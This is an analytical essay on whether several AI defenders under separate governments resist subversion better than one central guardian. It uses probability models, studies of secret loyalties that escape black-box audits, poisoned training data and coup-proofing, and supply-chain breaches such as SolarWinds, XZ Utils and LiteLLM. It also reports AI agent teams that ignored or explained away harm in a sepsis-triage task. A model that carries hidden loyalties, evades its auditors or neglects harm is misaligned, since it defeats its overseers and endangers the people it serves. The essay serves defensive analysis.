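Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of subverting a central guardian and a 10% chance of subverting each of seven independent defenders. The chance that exactly j of the seven fall follows the binomial formula:

P(j) = C(7, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁷⁻ʲ

Here C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the seven defenders fall. For example, there are 21 possible pairs and 35 possible groups of three.

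| Defenders that fall | Calculation | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9⁷ | 47.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ | 37.2% | 52% |
| 2 | 21 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵ | 12.4% | 15% |
| 3 | 35 × 0.1³ × 0.9⁴ | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ | 0.26% | 0.27% |

The chance that at least one defender falls is 100% minus the first row, or 52%. Subtracting each later row from the previous result gives the next figure in the last column.

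An attacker who needs to subvert only one defender, no matter which, is 26 times as likely to succeed as one who targets the guardian, but gains less. Breaking unsigned agreement is also slightly easier than subverting the guardian, with a 2.6% chance of success. Subverting a majority is about seven times as hard as subverting the guardian, with a 0.27% chance of success, even though each defender is five times as easy to subvert.

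The members could be weaker still. Subverting a majority of the seven would be as hard as subverting the guardian even if each member had about a 17% chance of falling. But if a single failure is enough, each member's chance of falling would have to be below 0.3% to match the guardian, so each of the seven governments would need a system about seven times as secure.

Owners can make a joint power harder to seize by requiring more votes, but this also makes it easier to block. If an action takes k votes out of n, an attacker can force it with k subverted defenders and block it with n − k + 1. When the rule is four votes out of seven, forcing and blocking each take four subverted defenders. When the rule is five votes, the chance that an attacker can force an action falls to about 0.02%, but three subverted defenders can now block one, and the chance of that is 2.6%. A unanimity rule would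 cut the chance of a forced action to one in ten million, but it would give an attacker a 52% chance of getting a veto over every emergency measure, which may be all that a group planning to release a pathogen wants.

The number of defenders an attacker must subvert also depends on how missing votes are counted. *Defending Threshold Voting Systems With Identical Voting Units* (Levitin and Hausken, 2013) analyses systems that act when a set fraction of the non-abstaining units vote in favour. If seven defenders used such a rule with a simple majority, an attacker could subvert three and knock two others offline, and would then control three of the five remaining votes. Counting absent members as votes against action would prevent this, but it would also let the attacker block decisions by knocking out four.

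### What a fixed budget buys

The 10% in this example was an assumption, and it needs a reason. Economists who study conflict often use a contest function, which turns the efforts of two sides into a chance of winning. In the simplest version, an attacker who spends a against a defender who spends d succeeds with probability

p = a / (a + d)

Under this function, the attacker succeeds half the time if the two sides spend the same, and a guardian must outspend its attacker 49 to 1 to fall only 2% of the time. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (Xu and Lui, 2022) uses a more general form of the function for attacks on computer networks.

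If the guardian's owners divide that budget equally among seven defenders, each one outspends the attacker by only 7 to 1 when the attacker can use its full effort against every defender in turn. Each then falls with probability 1/8, or 12.5%, which is close to the assumed 10%. But if the attacker must also split a fixed budget seven ways, each defender again has a 49 to 1 advantage and a 2% chance of falling, so it is no weaker than the single guardian.

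The table gives the attacker's chances when both sides divide fixed budgets evenly.

| Defenders the attacker must subvert | Attacker has half the defenders' total budget | Equal budgets | Attacker has double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (central guardian) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 of 7 | 0.94 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
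| 7 of 7 | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

With equal budgets, a majority of seven defenders is exactly as hard to subvert as one guardian. If the attacker has half the defenders' budget, dividing the defence cuts the attacker's chance of control from 0.33 to 0.17, but if the attacker has double their budget, dividing raises that chance from 0.67 to 0.83. Independent defenders under majority rule therefore increase the richer side's advantage, much as a best-of-seven series favours the better team more than a single game does. A coalition of rich governments worried about terrorists should prefer to divide its defence, at least for joint powers, while a small alliance facing a great power would do better to spend its whole budget on one guardian.

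Assuming an even spread doesn't favor the defenders, because under this contest function an attacker does worse by concentrating on a few targets. An attacker whose budget equals the defenders' has a 50% chance of winning a majority by attacking all seven, but only about a 16% chance of winning all four if it puts everything into four. Even an attacker who needs only one defender does better by attacking all seven (99%) than by putting everything into one (88%).

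Klumpp and Konrad (2018), in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, proved a stronger result for sequential attacks. When two sides with fixed budgets fight a series of battles and the first to win a majority wins overall, the only equilibrium is for each side to spend the same amount on every battle. This holds for many contest functions besides a/(a + d). Winning early battles brings a side closer to a majority but does not improve its odds in the next battle.

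The theorem assumes that neither side can add to its budget once the fighting starts. In earlier models without that limit, players spend more on the early battles, and those who win them become more likely to win later ones. A state-run campaign that gets more money from its government after its first success is closer to these earlier models. The results also depend on the contest function. Xu and Lui also examine one in which the chance of a breach is the attacker's effectiveness multiplied by the defender's ineffectiveness. In that case, both sides may ignore the less valuable targets, and the attacker sometimes avoids valuable ones that are well protected.

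Research on voting machines and sensors has produced a similar result, in which the best number of defenders is either one or as many as possible. Levitin, Hausken and Ben Haim (2013) analysed a game in which a defender chooses and protects a set of voting units and an attacker then strikes some of them. The result holds if the defender protects every unit. The same pattern appears in the simple contest model. Against an attacker with half the defenders' budget, the chance of losing control falls from 33% with one defender to 17% with seven and 9% with fifteen. Against an attacker with a larger budget than the defenders, each enlargement of the group raises that chance.

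But additional defenders cost money to build as well as to protect. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models an owner who divides a budget between buying more units, such as generators, and protecting them. The attacker spreads effort over all the units or a chosen subset, and the damage is the demand that the surviving units cannot meet. Another of their papers, *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*, adds accidents and considers systems that keep working as long as one unit survives.

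These models fit sabotage better than subversion. A spare generator raises the threshold because a saboteur must destroy it too, but a spare defender that can act alone gives a subverter another way in. Owners who add defenders to keep the service running could therefore make it easier to misuse.

Two of the model's assumptions matter much more than the rest. The first is that the defenders share the budget a single guardian would have had, and the second is that the attacker must pay separately for each target. Suppose seven governments each spend as much on their own defender as all seven together would have spent on a guardian, and the attacker has that same amount but must split it seven ways. The attacker then has a 12.5% chance against each defender and a 0.6% chance of subverting a majority, compared with a 50% chance against the guardian. If instead the seven governments split one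 guardian's budget and the attacker can use its full strength against each defender, it subverts a majority 99.4% of the time.

Real cases would lie somewhere between these extremes. Governments that would contribute little to a shared guardian might pay willingly for a system they control. But RAND observes that states reuse their hacking tools, which suggests that attackers do not start from nothing with each new target. They do have to recruit new insiders in each country, because an engineer recruited in one country's programme cannot get them into another's.

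### Owners who protect only themselves

So far the seven have divided their money evenly, but separate owners rarely have equal money or equal skill. An attacker who can see which ones are weak will start with those. If c₁ is the cost of subverting the cheapest defender, c₂ the next cheapest and so on, the cost of subverting k of them is

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the seven defenders would cost $10 million, $15 million, $25 million, $50 million, $200 million, $300 million and $400 million to subvert. Subverting all seven would cost $1 billion, but an adversary who needs only a majority could subvert the four cheapest for $100 million. The three strongest account for 90% of the total but don't make a majority more expensive to subvert. If the owners could even out their security without changing the total, subverting a majority would cost about $570 million.

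*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) describes systems in which even a large security budget achieves little, because an attacker who finds one valuable target protected moves to another. It proposes measuring how much damage a given investment would prevent, and looking to other policies, such as deterrence or emergency response, when the investment would prevent very little. By that measure, more spending by the richest of the seven governments would do almost nothing to protect the joint vote, and a grant to the fourth-weakest government or any weaker one would help much more.

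Whether a rich owner would pay for a neighbour's security depends on what the owner stands to lose. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies defenders who each care only about their own targets. The attacker sees how well each target is protected and strikes the least protected one, so each defender has a reason to be slightly better protected than the others. If protection costs less than the target is worth, they keep outdoing one another until all are fully protected.

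If each of seven targets is worth $5 million to its owner and costs $1 million to protect, the owners will together spend $7 million to avoid a single $5 million loss. In this simple version, the waste grows in proportion to the number of defenders. Lou and colleagues found that the waste stays within a fixed limit under more general assumptions about what owners gain and lose.

Waste of this kind arises because a protected owner can divert the attacker to somebody else and suffer no harm. It would help distributed defence by leaving every member well protected, but all seven governments suffer when four subverted defenders can cut off a country or let a pandemic through. Each government then pays the full cost of its own security and receives only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to spend too little and rely on the others.

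Lou and colleagues also simulated networks in which damage could spread from one target to the next. When damage spread easily, dividing control among a moderate number of owners led them to spend far too little on security, but dividing it much further could bring spending close to the ideal. When damage spread less easily, more division led to more overspending. Mavronicolas, Monien and Papadopoulou (2018), in *How Many Attackers Can Selfish Defenders Catch?*, found a similar problem with intermediate numbers in a different model, where defenders compete for credit for stopping viruses. Some networks allow the best possible protection with few defenders or very many, but no network does for a range of numbers in between.

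The two models are too unlike a handful of governments with AI systems to show whether seven is a bad number, but they give reason to doubt that separate owners will each protect their own systems as well as a single owner would protect all of them. A treaty could set a minimum standard, though small members might struggle to meet it, because an isolated network and screened engineers cost a small defender almost as much as a large one.

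### Attackers who can wait

These figures treat the attack as a single episode. A state running a long campaign could subvert one defender this year and another a decade later, and keep both. Suppose each of the seven defenders is as secure as the guardian, with a 1% chance of being subverted each year, and that a subverted defender stays subverted. Over 50 years, the attacker would have about a 40% chance of subverting the guardian and a 28% chance of subverting a majority of the seven, which is not much lower.

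If the owners instead found and restored every subverted defender by the end of each year, the attacker would need four to fall within the same year. The chance of that happening at any time in the 50 years would be less than one in 50,000. A high threshold gives most of its protection only if somebody discovers the first subverted defender before the attacker subverts a fourth.

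## Whether honest defenders notice a subverted one

The operators of a central guardian would have to find a hidden compromise themselves, perhaps with help from outside inspectors. Distributed defenders could also watch one another. Each new defender gives the attacker another target, but it also helps protect the group if honest defenders reliably expose a subverted one before the attacker controls enough of them to win a vote. For this to work, some defenders must remain honest, see the subverted defender's work, recognize that something is wrong, and act.

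### Why one disloyal model need not mean several

In May 2026 Banerjee made an explicit case for mutual checking. It was part of a longer argument that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI system acquires goals its makers did not intend. Misalignment can arise in ordinary training, so if it is very hard to prevent, several developers may produce misaligned models at the same time. A secret loyalty has to be installed by somebody, and a single actor is unlikely to infiltrate every leading developer. If one company's model secretly serves a particular person, the other companies' models probably do not. A government that suspects one model could therefore give the same problem to models from several companies and investigate where their answers differ.

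Banerjee allows two exceptions. One actor might compromise every leading developer, or one developer might pull so far ahead that nobody else has a model good enough to check its work. He thinks one company is more likely than not to pull ahead, because he expects AI progress to accelerate. He would still have models check each other, but he doesn't expect that alone to solve the problem.

Almost by definition, somebody has to install a secret loyalty. Grok 4's apparently unplanned deference to Musk is a partial exception, but it affected only one company's model. It is less clear that each disloyal model needs its own break-in. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the same tampered data could shift the opinions of models from several developers in the same direction, though by very different amounts. A shift in opinion is far simpler than a loyalty that makes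 a model scheme, so this result is only a warning that one act of tampering can reach several companies at once.

Banerjee's argument also covers only loyalties that somebody planted. If he is right that misalignment tends to affect models from many developers at once, the models doing the checking could be untrustworthy even if no attacker has tampered with them.

### How many developers an attacker must reach

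An attacker can succeed without subverting every developer. If three models check each other's work, two subverted ones can outvote the honest one and make it look faulty.

There are also few leading developers to choose from. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on a demanding science test, and expected rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects further. If seven governments each want a leading model and only three companies make one, the most even split possible has one company supplying three governments and the other two supplying two each. An attacker who subverts the model with three users and either of the others then controls five of the seven defenders, so two attacks are enough to win a majority vote that would take four if every defender used a different model.

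Whether anyone could reach two or three developers depends on the attacker. A chief executive or an engineer with a grievance has access to one company, and Banerjee's argument is convincing against them. It is much less convincing against a state, partly because he expects several states to have secret insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research, which is also when he expects secret loyalties to become dangerous. An insider may not be able to retrain a model without anyone noticing, but a state with people in every company has already overcome much of the difficulty that was supposed to keep it out of most of them.

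### What peers can see

Banerjee imagines models that all work on the same problem, whereas separate defenders would mostly work on different ones. The defender that screens one country's DNA orders sees orders that the other six never receive. If it clears a dangerous one, nobody has a second answer to compare. Its owners could send copies of every order to a peer, but governments may not want foreigners to read their companies' trade secrets or their citizens' data. Each peer that holds copies also gives spies another place to steal them from.

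The owners could share a random sample instead. A sample would reveal systematic bias, but it is bad at catching an attacker who needs only one exception. If peers recheck 5% of orders at random, they will miss a single planted exception 95% of the time. They would do better to recheck the most dangerous orders, provided someone other than the screening defender decides which those are.

Joint decisions are easier to compare, because every defender examines the evidence before voting on whether to cut a country off from the network. But if honest defenders disagree with each other on 2% of 10,000 cases a month, investigators have to look into 200 disagreements, and a competent subverted defender will make its disagreements resemble the honest ones.

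Owners could also test each other's models directly, though outside testing has a poor record so far. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report planting secret loyalties in Qwen models. Standard tests exposed these loyalties only when the tester knew whom the model served. Even then, no test drew a revealing response more than 17% of the time, and some versions of the model revealed almost nothing.

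These rates are per response, so a tester who guesses the right person can keep asking. Banerjee thinks the guessing is manageable. He counts about 25 people whom a secret loyalty is most likely to serve, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Testing for 25 names is easy, but a more capable model might learn to recognize such questions.

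Lamerton and Roger had more success when they checked the training data, which requires access. Forethought recommends giving auditors a model's internals, its training data and ideally its training code. A government might grant this access to its own inspectors, but it has little reason to grant it to a rival whose defender is on the same council. So the peers with the strongest motive to look for a subverted defender may get the least access.

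Separate control has one clear advantage here. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* points out that the only agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great leverage over the companies that build the models. If a president wanted a guardian to be loyal to him, the people responsible for finding out would be his own employees. With seven governments, at least some of the checkers would work for someone else.

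### Whether peers act on what they see

A defender that could notice a problem may not look for it, or may leave it to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found both failures when they compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

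Teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview chose much less safety than a single agent running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases their programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower. For two less capable models, the gap was about five points or less. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so capability did not predict how well a team would behave.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and when they did see harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues had the agents review each other's work, including reviews focused on safety, but this did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change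 any other agent's work.

None of these agents was a traitor, so the experiment tests whether honest models check at all, not whether they can recognize a subverted one. Defenders under separate governments may do worse, because staying out of each other's territory would be a legal duty as well as a habit. The remedy also brings back some of the danger of a central guardian, because whoever subverted a safety lead with power over every defender could call off an investigation or rewrite an honest system. A lead that could only inspect the other defenders and publish its findings would be a less valuable target.

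Even defenders that notice a subverted one may do nothing. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's work on coups, argued in August 2025 on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that secret control of 10% of a country's military AI systems would be enough for a plotter if the other 90% were designed to stay inactive in a constitutional crisis. He drew on political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory of ordinary coups, in which soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, and a small part of the army can prevail because nobody else knows how many would resist.

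Defenders that exchange signed votes would be harder to fool in this way, since each could count the votes itself. They would still need instructions for what to do when one of them breaks the rules. If they wait for humans, the attacker can keep acting until the humans agree, but if they disconnect the suspect at once, an attacker can use one subverted defender to frame an honest one.

### Buying from several providers

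Despite these difficulties, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommended in Forethought's 2025 report that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They were mainly worried about coups by heads of government, military officials or the leaders of AI companies. If several companies supply a country's autonomous weapons, they argued, a company that subverts its own products will not control enough weapons to take over. Systems from companies of similar ability can also monitor each other. With a single supplier, any hidden loyalty or security flaw would be in every system. Only the supplier's own staff would have the expertise to audit it, and the AI they used might itself be disloyal.

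The paper adds that buying from three arms companies offers little protection if all of them use one AI developer's models to design and operate their weapons, because that developer could subvert all three. Governments would therefore need several AI developers as well as several manufacturers. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* likewise advises governments to buy from different vendors, and to get the tools for testing a system from a different source than the system itself.

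Users can undo this diversity without meaning to. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a military has several AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters who hack that adviser can use it to tell nearly everybody that the coup already has the army's support. If one developer pulls ahead, as Banerjee expects, a government that insists on variety will have to give some of its defensive work to inferior systems.

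The recommendation helps less when an attacker needs to subvert only one defender. If five providers each protected a different port, a smuggler could go to the weakest, but getting a shipment through would be much harder if all five had to approve it.

### The risk of being caught several times

Watching need not be very good to matter, because an attacker who must subvert several defenders takes the risk of discovery several times. If each attempt has a probability q of ending the whole campaign, and the attempts are independent, the probability that k of them pass unnoticed is

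P = (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of being noticed, the chance that four attempts all go unnoticed is 41% (0.8⁴). To give the same protection, a central guardian would have to catch a single attempt 59% of the time.

| Chance that an attempt ends the campaign | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 7 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 48% |
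| 20% | 80% | 64% | 41% | 21% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 3% |

The table assumes that every attempt succeeds unless somebody notices it. If half of the unnoticed attempts fail and the attacker can repeat them, they have about a 67% chance of subverting a given defender before being caught, and about a 20% chance of subverting four.

The attacker also has to keep each subverted defender hidden while working on the next. Suppose it subverts one a year, and each has a 5% chance of exposure for every year it waits. By the time the fourth is subverted, the first three will have waited a combined six years, which lowers the chance of getting that far from 41% to about 30%. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that exposure can come later still, because somebody may invent a better test years afterwards and run it on a stored copy of the model. Owners could make such late exposure more likely by depositing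 a sealed copy of every version with a peer.

All of this depends on discovery ending the campaign, and an alarm at one defender isn't enough for that. The owner has to work out what happened and tell the others, who then have to check their own systems. The false Google certificate stayed in use for weeks after DigiNotar had found its intruder. To speed up such warnings, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and national security agencies would share intelligence about threats. Rival governments would find this harder, because a government that warned the others would also show them its defender's weakness and its own ability to detect attacks.

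Whether discovery ends a campaign also depends on the attacker. An engineer caught tampering with a model loses their job and probably never works for a leading developer again, so one discovery ends the campaign. Banerjee accepts that this is less true of a state, which is hard to remove from a network or prosecute. A state might lose one defender and carry on with the rest. If only a quarter of discoveries stopped it, a 20% chance of discovery on each attempt would mean a 5% chance of ending the campaign, and the state would get through four attempts without being stopped 81% of the time.

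An attacker can avoid the repeated risk of detection by attacking a supplier. If four of the seven defenders run the same company's model, the attacker needs to tamper with it only once, and the chance of passing unnoticed rises from 41% to 80%. Comparing the defenders' answers would not help much, because the four subverted defenders would agree and form a majority.

However, having more customers might make it more likely that someone notices a tampered product. If all seven defenders used it, and each had an independent 20% chance of finding the problem, at least one would find it 79% of the time. But customers who run similar tests on the same model will mostly miss the same things, so the real figure would be between 20% and 79%. It would be closer to 79% if customers each designed their own tests.

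### Rulers who divided their security forces

Human rulers have long faced a similar choice. An army strong enough to protect a government can also overthrow it, so many rulers maintain other forces, such as presidential guards, militias or militarized police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, Hamilton College's interview with the political scientist Erica De Bruin, explains that these forces must report to the government outside the military chain of command and be close enough to the centres of power to intercept a coup.

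De Bruin assembled the best available evidence on whether dividing the security forces helps rulers stay in power. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who divided their forces and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether the division had saved them. Her data also include rulers who divided their forces and fell.

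De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had divided their forces. Plotters might struggle to coordinate with commanders they rarely meet, or members of the other forces might fight back because a new regime could demote or disband them. She compared these explanations across sixteen coup attempts and found that the incentive to resist mattered more. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

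Dividing the forces did not reduce the number of coup attempts. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force, which De Bruin attributes to resentment in the army. The type of force seemed to matter. The risk rose after rulers created popular militias and intelligence services, but there was no statistically significant rise after they created presidential guards or militarized police. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin could not rule out another explanation: rulers who already expect a coup may be more likely both to create new forces and to face an attempt.

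The other major drawback is violence. Coups rarely lead to civil war, but they are more likely to when the army has an armed rival. De Bruin's example is the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless and another in 1965 became a civil war. In the Hamilton College interview, she adds that counterbalancing can weaken an army in battle and encourage repression of civilians.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, also found that such measures kept rulers in office longer but did not necessarily make officers less inclined to attempt a coup. Plotters can also bypass the divided forces by capturing the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts and found that this made success significantly more likely. A council of AI defenders might have a similar weak point if one official could suspend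 them all.

The history offers some support for distributed defence, but for a different reason than Banerjee's. The guards who stopped coups did not have to discover a hidden traitor, because a coup openly puts soldiers at the palace gates. De Bruin's findings are therefore evidence about whether the honest members of a divided force resist an open seizure of power, but little evidence about whether honest AI defenders would notice a subverted one that quietly clears a shipment.

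The reason for resisting may not apply to AI defenders either. A police commander fights because he expects to lose his position, while an AI defender has no career to protect unless its training has given it something similar. It will resist if its developers trained it to, or if its owners order it to. Governments that own defenders do have something to lose, so they might defend their share of control much as De Bruin's commanders did, but only if they find out in time to give the order.

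Plotters also have to win over soldiers, any of whom may refuse or report them. An attacker who alters one AI model changes every copy of it, so a whole force can switch sides without anyone being persuaded. De Bruin's data also leave out the insider most dangerous to a central guardian, a leader who seizes more power from within. She studied traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States. A president who orders changes to a defensive AI through the proper channels is attempting something closer to such a power grab than to a military coup.

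Her warning about escalation may apply more strongly to AI. Rival armies take hours to mobilize, and their commanders can telephone each other first. AI defenders designed to act at once against a misbehaving member could cut each other off within seconds of a false accusation. A group that only wanted the defences down for a week would then not have to subvert any more of them.

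## Finding the suppliers and software that defenders share

The odds that favoured seven defenders over one guardian were based on each defender being a separate job for the attacker. But seven governments could each hire their own guards and inspectors and still run the same software on the same chips, and an attacker who got into that software could skip most of the work. The defenders would then suffer correlated failure, meaning they would fail together more often than if their failures were independent. The owners have to compare what all seven depend on to find this danger, because even a careful inspection of one defender can't reveal it.

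### Tracing dependencies layer by layer

A defensive AI runs on a stack of other people's products. The chips are at the bottom, and most of them come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The cloud service or data centre, the operating system, and the software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, sit above them. Update channels deliver new versions of this software. The company that trained the model may have bought data from one vendor and hired another to test the result, and the owner's contractors have access to parts of the system.

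To trace these dependencies, each owner lists everything in its stack and everything its suppliers depend on. The owners then merge their lists and count how many defenders an attacker could reach by controlling each entry. The table shows the results for an invented group of seven defenders whose owners chose base models from three developers.

| Layer | Most defenders sharing one source | What the attacker could gain |
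|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7 | A way to halt the model, or perhaps to read and alter it |
| Cloud or data centre | 3 | Access to the weights, and control of the off switch |
| Operating system | 6 | Control of the machines |
| Software libraries | 7 | Passwords and keys, and through them other systems |
| Update channel | 4 | The ability to pass off altered software as genuine |
| Training-data vendor | 5 | A chance to plant poisoned data, or to steal training plans |
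| Contractors and testers | 2 | Legitimate access, or a false certificate of good health |
| Base model | 3 | Control of every defender built on it |

The owners of this group have been careful about the base model, so an attacker who subverted the most popular one would control three defenders, one short of a majority. But the attacker could reach four or more through any of five other layers. Reaching a defender may not be enough to subvert it, since a flaw in the chips might only let the attacker stop the machines, and poisoned data might have no effect. Owners therefore need two counts for each entry, one for subversion and one for sabotage.

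Such lists are hard to complete. An owner knows which companies it pays, but most software libraries are free, and their users have no contract with the volunteers who maintain them. Governments may also be reluctant to merge their lists, because a rival's spies could use a full inventory to choose which suppliers to attack.

### What one shared component does to the odds

In the earlier example, the attacker had a 2% chance of subverting the guardian and a 10% chance against each of seven independent defenders, which gave a 0.27% chance of subverting a majority. Now suppose all seven also use one shared component, and the attacker has a probability q of subverting all of them through it. If that fails, the attacker can still go after them one by one. The chance that a majority falls is then

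P = q + (1 − q) × 0.0027

If q is about 1.7%, a majority of the defenders is as easy to subvert as the guardian. If q is 5%, the chance of subverting a majority is 5.3%, more than twice the guardian's 2%. Better security at each defender would then barely help. If the seven owners halved their own risk from 10% to 5%, that chance would fall only to 5.0%.

Several small risks can add up to a large one. If the seven defenders shared a source at each of the eight layers in the table, and each source could independently give the attacker all seven, every source would need a q below about 0.22% for the group to stay harder to subvert than the guardian.

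But a guardian has suppliers too, so its total risk could not be 2% if it used the same component, with the same 5% risk. If its risk from everything else is 2%, its total is 6.9%, compared with 5.3% for a majority of the seven. The shared component removes most of the group's advantage but does not reverse it. A guardian is safer than the group only if its owners can avoid the component or protect it better, for example by making their own or by placing an order large enough to dictate the manufacturer's security.

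How many of the seven defenders use the component also matters. The next table assumes that the attacker can still try the remaining defenders separately, with a 10% chance of success against each.

| Defenders using the component | Chance of a majority once it falls | Value of q that makes the group as easy to subvert as the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | None |
| 2 | 8.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 34% | 5.1% |
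| 4 or more | 100% | 1.7% |

A supplier shared by two defenders can be fairly insecure without much danger to the joint vote, but one shared by four has to be about as secure as the guardian. Sharing hardly matters for powers that a single defender can abuse, because the attacker already had a 52% chance of subverting at least one of the seven, and a shared component with a q of 5% raises that only to 55%.

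### Three suppliers with very long reach

Nobody knows q for a real supplier, because no one has counted the suppliers that attackers tried and failed to compromise. Known cases do show how many customers one compromised supplier can expose and how long those customers can take to notice the compromise.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold software called Orion that large organizations used to manage their networks. In 2020, up to 18,000 of its customers installed updates that hackers had altered. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to the White House, the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. One of the agencies was the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect the government's civilian networks. The altered updates went out from March, but nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye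 investigated a break-in on its own network.

The hackers exploited about 0.6% of the customers they could have reached, probably because each further intrusion took staff time and risked exposure. Such selectivity would do little to protect seven defensive AI systems, which would be at the top of any list of targets.

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in February 2024 released a version containing a backdoor. The backdoor could have given whoever held the right key access to a large share of those servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about five weeks later while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. By then, only test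 versions and a few frequently updated versions of Linux had included it.

Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. The campaign needed patience and skill but not much money, and it failed because one engineer was unusually curious. The campaign shows why tracing has to go beyond paid suppliers, since a defender's owners might never have heard of XZ Utils.

The third case was an accident at CrowdStrike, which sells security software with deep access to the computers it protects. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines and hospitals relied on many of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair their machines by hand.

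An accident like this shows how quickly a trusted security vendor can disable its customers, even when they have nothing else in common, but not how hard it would be to do so on purpose. A group that wanted seven defensive systems down for a week would gain a lot by controlling such a vendor, and it wouldn't have to make any of the systems disloyal.

### From a security scanner to the AI developers

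In March 2026 attackers compromised several suppliers in turn and reached a company that sells training data to most of the leading AI developers. They started with Trivy, a free program that checks other software for known flaws. LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI models, ran Trivy automatically as part of its security checks. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the compromised scanner had access to the credentials LiteLLM used to publish new versions. On 24 March the attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

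Users downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI, the public repository that distributes most software written in Python, received the first warning 79 minutes after the upload and blocked the packages after about two and a half hours. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), however, they were available for only about 40 minutes. Thirteen users reported the problem. The attack was detected far sooner than the SolarWinds one, but the LiteLLM attackers stole from everyone at once, while the SolarWinds hackers picked their victims and stayed quiet.

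PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged edition shared the supplier but were unaffected, because that edition specifies exactly which releases to use. Owners tracing an update channel should therefore record how quickly each defender accepts new versions as well as which channel it uses. However, updating slowly also delays fixes for known flaws.

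Estimates of the total damage vary. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the security company CloudSEK put the number of affected organizations at more than 2,500. CloudSEK's list included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, which supply the bottom layers of many AI systems. CloudSEK warned that it had measured exposure and had not shown that attackers broke into every organization on the list. SOCRadar, another security company, later concluded that most of the listed organizations had probably been hit earlier, through Trivy.

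Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, confirmed a breach. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data and published samples. Reports that the breach exposed customers' data sets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed at the time.

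Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach and OpenAI began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article also says that the European Union's cybersecurity team traced a breach of the European Commission to the same campaign, so a weakness in one free scanner affected both a public authority and a supplier to the AI industry. In July, Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reported that Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of the breach. Mercor still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers at that time.

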